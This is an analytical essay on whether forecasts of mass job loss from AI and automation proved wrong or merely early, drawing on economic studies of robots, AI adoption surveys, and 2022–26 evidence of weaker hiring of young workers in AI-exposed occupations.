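A small or unrelated change can decide even a carefully worded bet. In a newer bet, the writer Freddie deBoer wagered that AI would not transform the American economy by 14 February 2029. To win, he needs every condition on a list to hold, including that no occupational category in the government's statistics loses half or more of its jobs. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, points out that deBoer could lose because one tiny category shrank from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. Apart from that risk, Kling gives him about a 60 percent chance of winning. A change in job titles could also make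 a category shrink enough for deBoer to lose, and such changes may explain part of the steep fall in the number of computer programmers.

### The bet that runs until 2035

One bet from just after the period is still open. Robert Atkinson, then president of ITIF, bet Chace that the American unemployment rate would be under 8 percent in 2035, according to ITIF (2017). The $400 stake goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Atkinson argued that automation raises productivity, which increases spending and investment and so creates new jobs.

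Chace replied in *A long bet* that earlier machines had mostly replaced muscle, while the next ones would replace thinking. Chace expected AI and robotics to become 128 times more powerful in ten years and 8,000 times in 20, which amounts to doubling about every 18 months. Chace thought the full effect on jobs would probably come after 2035 but should be appreciable by then.

Atkinson is ahead so far. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in December 2017, when the two announced the bet, and Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) gives 4 percent for November 2026. But the bet has more than eight years left, and AI has improved far more in the last few years than in the bet's first few.

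Either man could also win for the wrong reason. Average unemployment was above 8 percent in eight of the 78 years from 1948 to 2025, and AI caused none of those cases. A deep recession in 2035 could therefore win the bet for Chace. Atkinson could win even if machines had left millions of people without work, as long as enough of them had stopped looking for jobs. The published wording also doesn't specify whether "in the year 2035" means the average for the year or the rate in a particular month. In 2020 the average was 8.1 percent, but the December rate was 6.7 percent.

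## Why fewer jobs disappeared than the articles predicted

Fewer jobs disappeared mainly because machines replaced far fewer workers than the articles predicted. In 2017 fewer than 6 percent of American firms used any AI, and much of the threatened work was still too hard or too expensive to automate. When machines took over some tasks, employers usually kept workers to do the rest, and in some industries rising demand kept those workers busy. Economists who studied industrial robots did find job losses, but only in the hundreds of thousands over 17 years.

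Higher demand and new kinds of work can't be the main reason fewer jobs disappeared in the 2010s than the articles predicted. Productivity grew slowly that decade, which suggests that automation didn't displace many workers who then needed other jobs.

### Work that machines could not do

Driving is the clearest case, since driverless trucks have been slow to arrive. Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, points out that the Oxford label for taxi drivers was based on the assumption that vast records of roads, weather and drivers' behaviour would be available, and that gathering them was as much of an obstacle as building the machine.

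Exposure estimates still don't measure whether a machine can do the job in practice. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, compared 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, with the abilities that 774 occupations require. Heavy-truck drivers ranked seventh in exposure, although their occupation is growing, while telemarketers ranked third from last, although theirs is shrinking fast. The researchers call their measure an upper bound because it leaves out cost, safety rules and what today's robots can do.

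### Machines that firms were slow to adopt

A machine that works may still cost more than the labour it saves. In 2024 Maja Svanberg and colleagues at MIT estimated how often this was true of computer vision, which lets software inspect things through a camera. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, less than the system would cost. Across the economy, they found that the tasks worth automating at the prices of the time accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for such visual work.

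Factory robots also cost much more than the price of the machine. According to *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), about two-thirds of the cost goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain the robot. A fall in the machine's price therefore reduces the total cost by a much smaller percentage.

Laws can also protect jobs. Wolters cites an estimate that the average Airbus pilot flies by hand for only 3.5 minutes per flight, but American rules still require two pilots on an airliner. The pilots are there largely for the rare occasions when something goes wrong, so the share of flying time that software handles is a poor guide to how many pilots an airline needs.

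Even profitable automation takes time to spread. McKinsey's researchers assumed in 2017 that an automation product would take 5 to 16 years to reach half of its potential users once it was worth buying. On that assumption, a product that became worth buying in 2016 would reach half of them between 2021 and 2032. The researchers based the range partly on how quickly airbags, colour televisions and dishwashers spread, which is a rough guide to the spread of technology that requires a firm to reorganise its work.

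US Census Bureau surveys show that few firms used AI or robots at the time. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any AI-related technology in 2017, though these firms employed about 18 percent of workers. A survey covering 2016 to 2018 found that about 2 percent of firms used robots. In 2023 the bureau began asking firms about AI every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) gives the early results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data from the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the later ones.

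| Period | What the survey counted | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–18 | Robots | about 2% |
| 2017 | Any AI-related technology | under 6% |
| September 2023 | AI used to produce goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | AI used to produce goods or services | about 10% |
| November 2025 | AI used in any business function | 17.3% |
| September–October 2026 | AI used in any business function | 24.6% |

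Reported AI use jumped in late 2025 because the survey question became broader, so only figures from the same wording are comparable. Large firms use AI more. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it in October 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms used AI around the start of the year, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

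Other sources give much higher numbers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, but its payment records cover only a sample of businesses. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Yet the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so a firm can count as a user long before AI changes how many people it needs.

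Counts of robots are more informative than counts of the firms that use them. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) reports that American industry had 35 robots per 10,000 workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. Robots spread quickly after the press forecasts, but from a low level.

### Tasks taken, jobs left

Firms that adopted AI automated tasks much more often than they changed the size of their workforce. Kathryn Bonney and colleagues at the Census Bureau found in 2024 that about 27 percent of firms using AI had used it to replace some workers' tasks, but only about 5 percent reported any change in headcount, split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Tabarrok writes that when the bureau repeated the headcount question two years later, 2.3 percent of firms reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no change. These figures count firms,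 not jobs, so they can't rule out large cuts at a few big employers.

Automation has rarely eliminated whole occupations. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 census through 2010. Several had disappeared, but he attributed only one of those losses, elevator operators, mainly to automation. Telegraph operators, by contrast, lost their jobs because people stopped sending telegrams.

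Partial automation can still eliminate jobs. If software does 30 percent of each of ten clerks' work, seven clerks can handle the rest. Whether the employer keeps the other three depends largely on whether there is more work for them to do.

### When cheaper output creates more work

Automation reduces the labour needed for each unit of output, but it can also lower the price, and customers may then buy more. The price elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent. If labour per unit falls to a fraction a of its old level, and the price to a fraction p, employment changes by the factor

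a × p^(−e)

The first part is the labour saved, and the second is the growth in sales. Suppose each unit needs 30 percent less labour and the price falls by 20 percent, so a = 0.7 and p = 0.8:

- With e = 0.5, sales rise by 12 percent and jobs fall by about 22 percent (0.7 × 1.12 = 0.78).
- With e = 2, sales rise by 56 percent and jobs rise by about 9 percent (0.7 × 1.56 = 1.09).
- With e = 1.6, sales rise by about 43 percent and the number of jobs stays almost the same.

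The price falls by a smaller percentage than labour per unit here because wages are only part of the cost. Bessen assumes, more simply, that both fall by the same percentage, which puts the break-even point at e = 1.

Bessen used this idea to explain why American textile, steel and car makers added workers for decades while their productivity rose rapidly, then cut jobs as it kept rising. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. Makers of cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Imports caused some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s.

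His explanation is that people buy the most valuable uses of a product first. When cloth was expensive, a family might have bought one set of clothes each. As it became cheaper, they bought more clothes and then curtains, but eventually a lower price gave them little reason to buy more. His estimates of the elasticity fell accordingly:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
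| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates very rough. His model follows the employment figures closely, but those figures mostly rise and then fall smoothly, so other models might fit them as well. Population and incomes were also growing, and the model has to separate their effects from those of lower prices. The general pattern is more believable than any single number in the table.

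The formula also explains why lower prices did so little to protect cashiers' jobs. Suppose cashiers' pay makes up 3 percent of a supermarket's prices and self-checkout halves the number of cashiers needed per sale. Even if the shop passes on the entire saving, prices fall by only 1.5 percent. Sales would have to double to save every cashier's job, which would take a price elasticity of about 46, far higher than that of any grocery.

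Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to price. In the example with e = 0.5, jobs would hold steady if something such as an ageing population or a change in shopping habits raised sales by another 28 percent. This fits radiologists better than falling prices do, since insured patients rarely choose a scan because it has become cheaper. It also fits warehouses, where online orders created work that robots had not made cheaper. In both cases, much of the job growth probably had little to do with automation.

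### What robots did to employment

Industrial robots have the best evidence on cause and effect, because economists can compare places and firms that got many robots with similar ones that got few. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the United States into 722 local labour markets and studied the period from 1990 to 2007. They had no count of robots in each area, so they estimated each area's exposure from its industries:

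exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If a tenth of an area's workers make cars, car makers add 50 robots per thousand workers, and other local industries add none, the area's exposure is 5. American firms might have bought robots because of local conditions that also affected jobs. To reduce this problem, the two economists used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe to predict exposure in the United States.

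One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the local population with a job by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that got no robots. About a third of the lost jobs were in factories. Most of the rest were in shops, construction and local services, whose customers had less to spend.

Several checks support the local result. The most exposed areas had not been doing worse than others before 1990. The effect remained when the economists accounted for Chinese imports and when they left out the car industry. Other investment, including in computers, had no such negative effect.

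The national effect is harder to estimate because the comparison measures only how much worse one area did than another. Suppose a town installs 100 robots and ends up with 600 fewer jobs than a similar town without robots. The robots may have eliminated 600 jobs in the first town and had no effect on the second. Or they may have eliminated 300 jobs in the first town while cheaper goods created 300 in the second, leaving the national total unchanged.

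Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the national loss with a model of trade between areas, in which other areas benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits. They assumed, among other things, that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by about 30 percent. The model lowered the estimated loss to 3.3 jobs per robot, which amounts to 0.2 percentage points of the employment rate, or about 400,000 jobs.

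The Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* responded to a 2017 draft that estimated 360,000 to 670,000 lost jobs nationally. The institute, a think tank with close ties to American unions, accepted the draft's local estimates but rejected the national one, mainly because it came from a model rather than from data. The paper objected that the model assumed full employment in both 1990 and 2007 and ignored the role of unions in setting wages. It added that even the upper figure amounted to only about 40,000 jobs a year, and that imports from China had eliminated several times as many in the 2000s.

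The criticism of the national figure is fair because, as the VoxEU summary of the draft shows, the same local results produced either end of the range, depending mostly on how the model treated local services. But more realistic assumptions would not necessarily make the loss smaller. The institute's economists conceded that it could be larger if robots moved income from workers to owners who save more of it, which would weaken spending. The local losses are well supported, but the national figure could be anywhere from close to zero to somewhat above 400,000 jobs.

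Acemoglu and Restrepo also applied their estimates to two Boston Consulting Group forecasts of growth in the world's stock of robots from 2015 to 2025. If the stock quadrupled, the American employment rate would be 1 percentage point lower than otherwise. If it a little less than tripled, the rate would be 0.6 points lower. The stock had nearly tripled by 2024, close to the second forecast. At their conversion rate, 0.6 points is about 1.2 million jobs, or less than 1 percent of American payrolls in 2015. The true effect was probably smaller, since China has installed about half of the world's new robots in recent years.

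Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States, but its total employment did not suffer. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues applied nearly the same method to German counties from 1994 to 2014. Factories in exposed areas lost about half as many jobs per robot as in the United States, and new service jobs, especially in services sold to other businesses, fully made up for the losses. Most factory workers stayed with their employer and moved to different, often better-paid tasks. Those who had to leave lost earnings, and young people took service jobs as factory openings declined.

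Studies of individual firms seem to contradict the local losses, because firms that buy robots usually grow. Their rivals shrink, however.

| Country and years | Employment at firms that adopted robots | Employment at rivals | Industry total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 1990–2016 | about +10% | Fell | No estimate |
| France, 2010–15 | +10.9% | Fell | −3.2% |
| Netherlands, 2009–20 | +4% | Fell | No estimate |
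| United States, 2010–22 | +15% | Fell | About zero |

The Spanish figures come from VoxEU's *Robots and firms*, and the American ones from *Robots and Work*, which compares factories that adopted robots with similar ones nearby. The French study, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020), shows how job gains at firms that bought robots combine with job losses at their competitors. Only 598 of the 55,390 manufacturers in the study bought robots, but they were large and employed a fifth of the workers. Their growth added 0.7 percent to industry employment, while losses at competing firms subtracted 3.9 percent. These figures leave out any jobs that cheaper goods created in other industries.

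The growth these comparisons show at firms with robots is poor evidence that robots create jobs. A firm that wins a large order may hire people and buy robots at the same time, so some of these firms would have grown anyway.

A firm's total headcount can rise while the workers whose tasks it automates do worse. The Dutch study also followed individual workers, and found that after a firm adopted robots, hourly pay was 5.4 percent lower for workers whose tasks robots could do and 3.4 percent higher for the others. Part of the gap existed because robot-buying firms already employed different kinds of people. When Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen compared the same workers over time, the effects shrank to a loss of 1 percent and a gain of 1.5 percent. Workers whose tasks robots could do were also less likely to stay employed.

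### New kinds of work

People also move into new kinds of jobs. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which records how Americans describe their work. They estimated that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had a kind of job that the index had not listed in 1940. Hypnotherapists first appeared in 1980, and wind turbine technicians in 2010.

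The researchers then compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations, to separate inventions that do a worker's tasks from those that make the worker's output more useful or valuable. New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many inventions of the second kind, and employment in those occupations grew. Employment shrank where inventions took over tasks, and this effect was stronger after 1980. New work had also become less common in middle-paid factory and office jobs, and more common in well-paid professions and low-paid services.

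New kinds of jobs appear too slowly to explain much of what happened in the decade after 2015. If workers had moved into them at a steady pace from 1940 to 2018, about 11 percent would have done so every ten years. Even that figure may be too high, because a new job title can describe old work. The largest increase in employment since 2015 was among home health and personal care aides, whose work is very old. Displaced workers in this period were more likely to find openings in growing occupations that already existed.

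### Which explanation fits which job

No study divides the jobs that survived among the five explanations, so the table gives the most likely one for each occupation.

| Occupation | Change in jobs since 2015 | Main reason | What could change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | +23% | Machines could not do the work | Cheap driverless trucks that many states allow |
| Radiologists | Growth | Software did part of the job while demand for scans grew | Software that can report on most scans alone, with regulators' approval |
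| Warehouse workers | About double | Online orders grew, and robots were poor at picking varied goods | Robots that pick most goods cheaply |
| Accountants and auditors | +18% | Software took tasks and left the rest of the job | Software that also handles questions and judgement |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | −7% | Robots could do only a small part of the work | Cheap general-purpose robots |
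| Cashiers | −11% | Little protection: cheaper checkout barely raises sales | Already declining |
| Bank tellers | −34% | New branches protected them until about 2010, then customers moved to phones | Already declining |

Truck drivers' protection is the least durable because it depends on a technical problem that companies are now solving. Once they solve it, high costs and slow reorganisation would only delay job losses. Sartor and colleagues expect that robots able to adapt to new tasks without special programming will be cheaper and faster to install, which would shorten the delay. Legal requirements can last much longer, as they have for pilots, but a legislature can remove them in a single vote.

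Demand protects jobs less well as machines take over more of the work. The next table extends the earlier example, assuming that labour is two-thirds of the original cost, the machines cost nothing, and firms pass on all savings to customers.

| Labour still needed per unit | New price | Elasticity needed to keep all jobs | Change in jobs if e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 1.6 | +9% |
| 50% | 67% | 1.7 | +13% |
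| 30% | 53% | 1.9 | +5% |
| 10% | 40% | 2.5 | −38% |

Even if the elasticity of demand stays the same, automation first adds jobs and later removes them, because prices can't fall below the cost of materials and equipment, and sales eventually stop growing fast enough to make up for the labour saved. If a machine does all of the work, no amount of demand keeps anyone employed in it. Early job growth is therefore weak evidence about what happens in later stages of automation. Bessen limited his argument to the next ten or twenty years for this reason, and because demand might be satisfied by then.

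New kinds of work could keep people employed after that, but only in tasks that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Wind turbines created jobs for technicians because no robot could climb a turbine and repair it. If machines could learn a new task as soon as it appeared, employers would not need many people to do it.

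## Whether the forecasts were early rather than wrong

Several of the forecasts still have years to run, and AI can now do much of the office work that it could not do in 2016. Since late 2022, American employers have hired fewer young people into jobs that AI could affect. But in the largest payroll study the shortfall is only about 1 percent of all jobs, and AI may explain only part of it. Many of the jobs now most exposed to AI had low or middling automation risk scores in 2013. The new evidence therefore supports recent warnings about AI better than it supports the forecasts of 2015–16.

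### Late losses or a failed forecast

The "decade or two" that Frey and Osborne gave in 2013 runs to 2033. Vivek Wadhwa's 15-year forecast runs to about 2032, and Moshe Vardi's 30-year forecast to about 2046. Defenders of these forecasts can fairly say it is too soon to judge them.

A better defence of the forecasts is that so many jobs survived because the machines of the 2010s could not do most of the threatened work, or cost too much, and both obstacles can disappear. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) notes that AI's score on software engineering tests rose from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Language models also write, translate and answer customers' questions. The failure of forecasts made when machines were much weaker is therefore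 poor evidence about how these systems will affect employment.

This defence can excuse any forecast without a firm deadline. Someone who predicts a recession every year will eventually be right, but nobody learns anything from the prediction. The defence also doesn't apply to forecasts whose dates have passed. If robots halve warehouse employment in 2035, Ethan Mollick will still have been wrong about 2026. The date matters to people who act on a forecast. A student who avoided accounting in 2016 because of forecasts that machines would soon take it over missed a decade of growth in the occupation.

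In a March 2026 study for Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory recall a well-known attempt to measure which American jobs could move abroad. It identified about a quarter of them as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. One could also call that estimate early rather than wrong, no matter how much time had passed.

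It is fair to call a forecast early rather than wrong only if the losses come before its own deadline, in the jobs it named, and because machines took over the work. The studies of employment since 2022 mainly address the last two conditions.

### The gap among young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a payroll company, to follow a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up substantially.

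Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by 10 percent. Dividing one level by the other gives the study's main result:

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

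The effect on total employment is small because people aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample. In November 2022, about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups, which is at most 5.7 percent of all workers. A 21 percent shortfall from that number is no more than 1.2 percent of all jobs.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts and 30 leave each year. If it hires 24 replacements instead of 30, it has 94 analysts a year later without dismissing anyone. The people it would have hired may take other work, stay at university or spend longer looking for a job.

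Some details point toward AI. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do a task for them. Where they mostly use it as an aid, young people's employment showed no similar decline. The gap also widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. (The 16 percent in the November 2025 version of the paper comes from a different calculation, which adjusts for changes at each firm.)

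Other details are harder to explain if AI was the only cause. The next table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using firms the researchers could follow back to 2018.

| What the researchers took into account | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
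| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, and possibly chance |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, which could have two explanations. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without this adjustment as a range.

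The study also doesn't match national data well. From 2022 to 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll records but 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could have been zero. The two sources showed similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference came from education, health and public administration. Revised population estimates may have distorted the survey, but the safest conclusion is that the gap is real in office industries and uncertain elsewhere.

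*No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the paper, says it is not yet clear how much of the gap AI caused.

### Surveys and unemployment claims

The Yale Budget Lab looked for changes across the whole economy. Its researchers explain in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. They found that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later report, quoted by Fortune (2026), called fears about AI's effect on the labour market "largely speculative". Comparing the mix of occupations is a good test of the 2015–16 forecasts, which predicted huge job losses, but it is too coarse to detect weaker hiring of people in their early twenties.

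Massenkoff and McCrory used the government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI and the 30 percent whose tasks hardly appeared in Claude's records. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The study's method could detect a difference of about 1 percentage point. In a group the size of a quarter of the American labour force, which is more than 40 million people, roughly 400,000 could have become unemployed without being detected. The study did find that 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14 percent lower than in 2022. That result was barely statistically significant, but it fits the payroll evidence. Anthropic sells the technology, which is a reason to want other evidence as well.

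Studies from the regional Federal Reserve banks mostly agree that young people are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI. In *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas bank found that exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and thought the effect on total unemployment was slight. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland bank found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were not losing their jobs faster, but unemployed workers took longer to find new ones.

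Even in job-finding, AI explains only part of the decline. In *Aggregate or Structural?*, a Richmond Fed study, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) attribute about half of the national fall in job-finding since mid-2023 to workers in occupations less exposed to AI.

California has the most direct records of layoffs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026), Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues sorted unemployment claims by how exposed each claimant's last occupation was to AI. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 27.8 percent of claims in 2017–19 and 30.3 percent in 2023–25. The researchers found no statistically significant statewide increase through May 2026.

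Among people with a bachelor's degree, though, monthly claims from highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from exposed workers also rose by more than half in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed high. Hyman and colleagues checked whether the records could detect layoffs linked to AI by looking at six large employers that had announced such layoffs. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58 percent of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

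Studies of new graduates have produced different results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. These results can both be right, because problems for computer science graduates may hardly show in an average of all graduates, and someone in a badly paid shop job is not unemployed.

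Evidence from other countries is also mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites research that found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in Britain since 2022. But Hyman and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Danish administrative records by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that firms adopting AI did not significantly change their employment patterns.

### Why the studies disagree

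Separating hiring from layoffs resolves much of the disagreement. Benefit claims don't capture jobs that firms never advertised, and many young people haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. The household survey often misses them too, because it assigns unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, and a new graduate may never have had one. Payroll records show the shortfall in workers, but not what happened to the people who weren't hired.

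The results also depend on how a study measures exposure. Some studies rate what a language model could do, and others count what people use one for. Massenkoff and McCrory found that models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, while records of Claude's use covered only 33 percent. The first approach counts many workers as exposed even though their employers have barely begun to use AI, which makes any effect look smaller. The second depends on who uses one company's product, and Claude's users are disproportionately programmers.

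Some of the remaining disagreement between studies is due to timing. In August 2025 the think tank EIG reported that unemployment was rising faster among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed. Kaymak studied a period that ended later and found the opposite.

The most serious rival explanation is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the Stanford interpretation of the payroll data is flawed and that AI is not the most plausible cause. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, and beginners depend most on new openings. But rates have since peaked and fallen, while the gap has kept growing. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates also made almost no difference, though the adjustment is imperfect because it relies on data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects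 on industries that make goods.

The end of the pandemic hiring boom explains the first year better than the later ones. Technology firms hired heavily while people worked from home, then cut back. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, the payroll data show young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rising by 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by 30. A return to the 2018–19 level would account for 13 of those 30 points and leave 17 unexplained. California's claims also fit the end of the boom, because the exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT appeared.

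The explanations based on interest rates and the pandemic have weakened with time, so AI probably caused some of the fall in the hiring of young people after 2023, but none of these studies can show how much.

### Different jobs from those on the old list

A loss of programming jobs would not make a forecast of lost truck-driving jobs correct. Massenkoff and McCrory rank computer programmers as the occupation most exposed to language models, with 75 percent of their work covered, followed by customer service representatives. Frey and Osborne had given programmers a score of 0.48 and application developers only 0.04, so neither counted as high risk.

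Broady and colleagues compared the old scores with newer ones based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant. The newer scores reflect how much of an occupation's work Copilot could help with, and how successfully.

| Occupation | Automation risk score, 2013 | AI applicability score | Change in jobs, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 | 0.49 | −9% |
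| Writers and authors | 0.04 | 0.45 | +4% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | 0.44 | −7% |
| Telemarketers | 0.99 | 0.40 | −51% |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Editors | 0.06 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Dishwashers | 0.77 | 0.02 | −8% |
| Roofers | 0.90 | 0.01 | +5% |
| Forklift and industrial tractor drivers | 0.93 | 0.01 | +28% |

The comparison covers 70 occupations from the top and bottom of the newer ranking. Only 15 of the 36 rated high-risk in 2013 are near the top of the newer ranking, compared with 12 of the 16 that scored below 0.3 in 2013. Leaving out the middle of the ranking exaggerates the contrast, but the two lists clearly differ.

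They differ because progress came in an unexpected order. Frey and Osborne expected work that needs creative and social intelligence to be hard to automate. But language models are good at writing, and they averaged 82 percent on one set of emotional intelligence tests cited by Broady and colleagues, compared with 56 percent for people. Robots have improved too, but dishwashing and roofing are still hard to automate.

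The lists do overlap in clerical work. Data entry, telephone sales and routine bookkeeping were rated high-risk in 2013 and are exposed to language models today. David Ignatius named clerks and accountants in 2016, so heavy losses among them in the next few years would support that part of the forecast. Losses among drivers would also support the forecast, but those losses depend on driverless vehicles, not chatbots.

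Employment has not yet generally fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment grew by 4 percent in the occupations most suited to Copilot and shrank by 1 percent in those least suited to it. The pandemic affects that comparison because it hit manual jobs hardest. Employment in the most suited group also fell slightly in the last year.

Frey and Osborne revised their views after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work: A Reappraisal*, they accepted that AI could now do some creative and social work, though they still expected face-to-face contact to protect many jobs. They also thought language models would let less skilled people compete for work such as writing, which could lower pay without eliminating the jobs. This changes the theory behind their 2013 scores, so it is hard to describe those scores as merely early.

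Derek Thompson has found the recent evidence hard to interpret. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, written in 2025 after the first version of the Stanford paper, he said he was thinking about changing his mind "again". If entry-level hiring keeps declining, that would fit his 2015 forecast of slow pressure on work better than it would fit the more dramatic forecasts.

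### What each side should see, and by when

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That period ends in 2030, before the deadlines of most of the older forecasts. The table lists his warning with the older forecasts whose deadlines have not yet passed.

| Deadline | Forecast | What would support it | What would count against it |
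|---|---|---|---|
| May 2030 | Amodei: AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Young people's employment in exposed office jobs falls by about half | The decline stays near the 11% of mid-2026, or reverses when hiring recovers |
| About 2032 | Wadhwa: most jobs requiring human labour and intellect disappear | Total employment falls by more than half | The prime-age employment rate stays near 80% |
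| 2033 | Frey and Osborne's scores, read as a rough timeline | Most jobs in the high-risk occupations of 2013 disappear | Those occupations employ about as many people as in 2013 |
| About 2046 | Vardi: half of the world's population may have no job | Employment rates fall sharply at every working age | Ageing accounts for most of any decline |

If AI is the cause and the losses are only beginning, several signs should appear before mass unemployment does. The hiring gap should spread to workers in their thirties and forties, and benefit claims from occupations exposed to AI should rise outside the technology industry. Output per worker should grow quickly in the firms that cut staff. If AI is a minor cause, the hiring gap should narrow once employers resume normal hiring, even as AI models keep improving.

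The 2033 deadline already looks very hard to meet. The high-risk occupations had about 65 million jobs in 2010. Losing even half that number between the start of 2027 and the end of 2033 would mean losing more than 4.6 million jobs a year. American payrolls fell at roughly that rate during the 2007–09 recession, but for only about two years.
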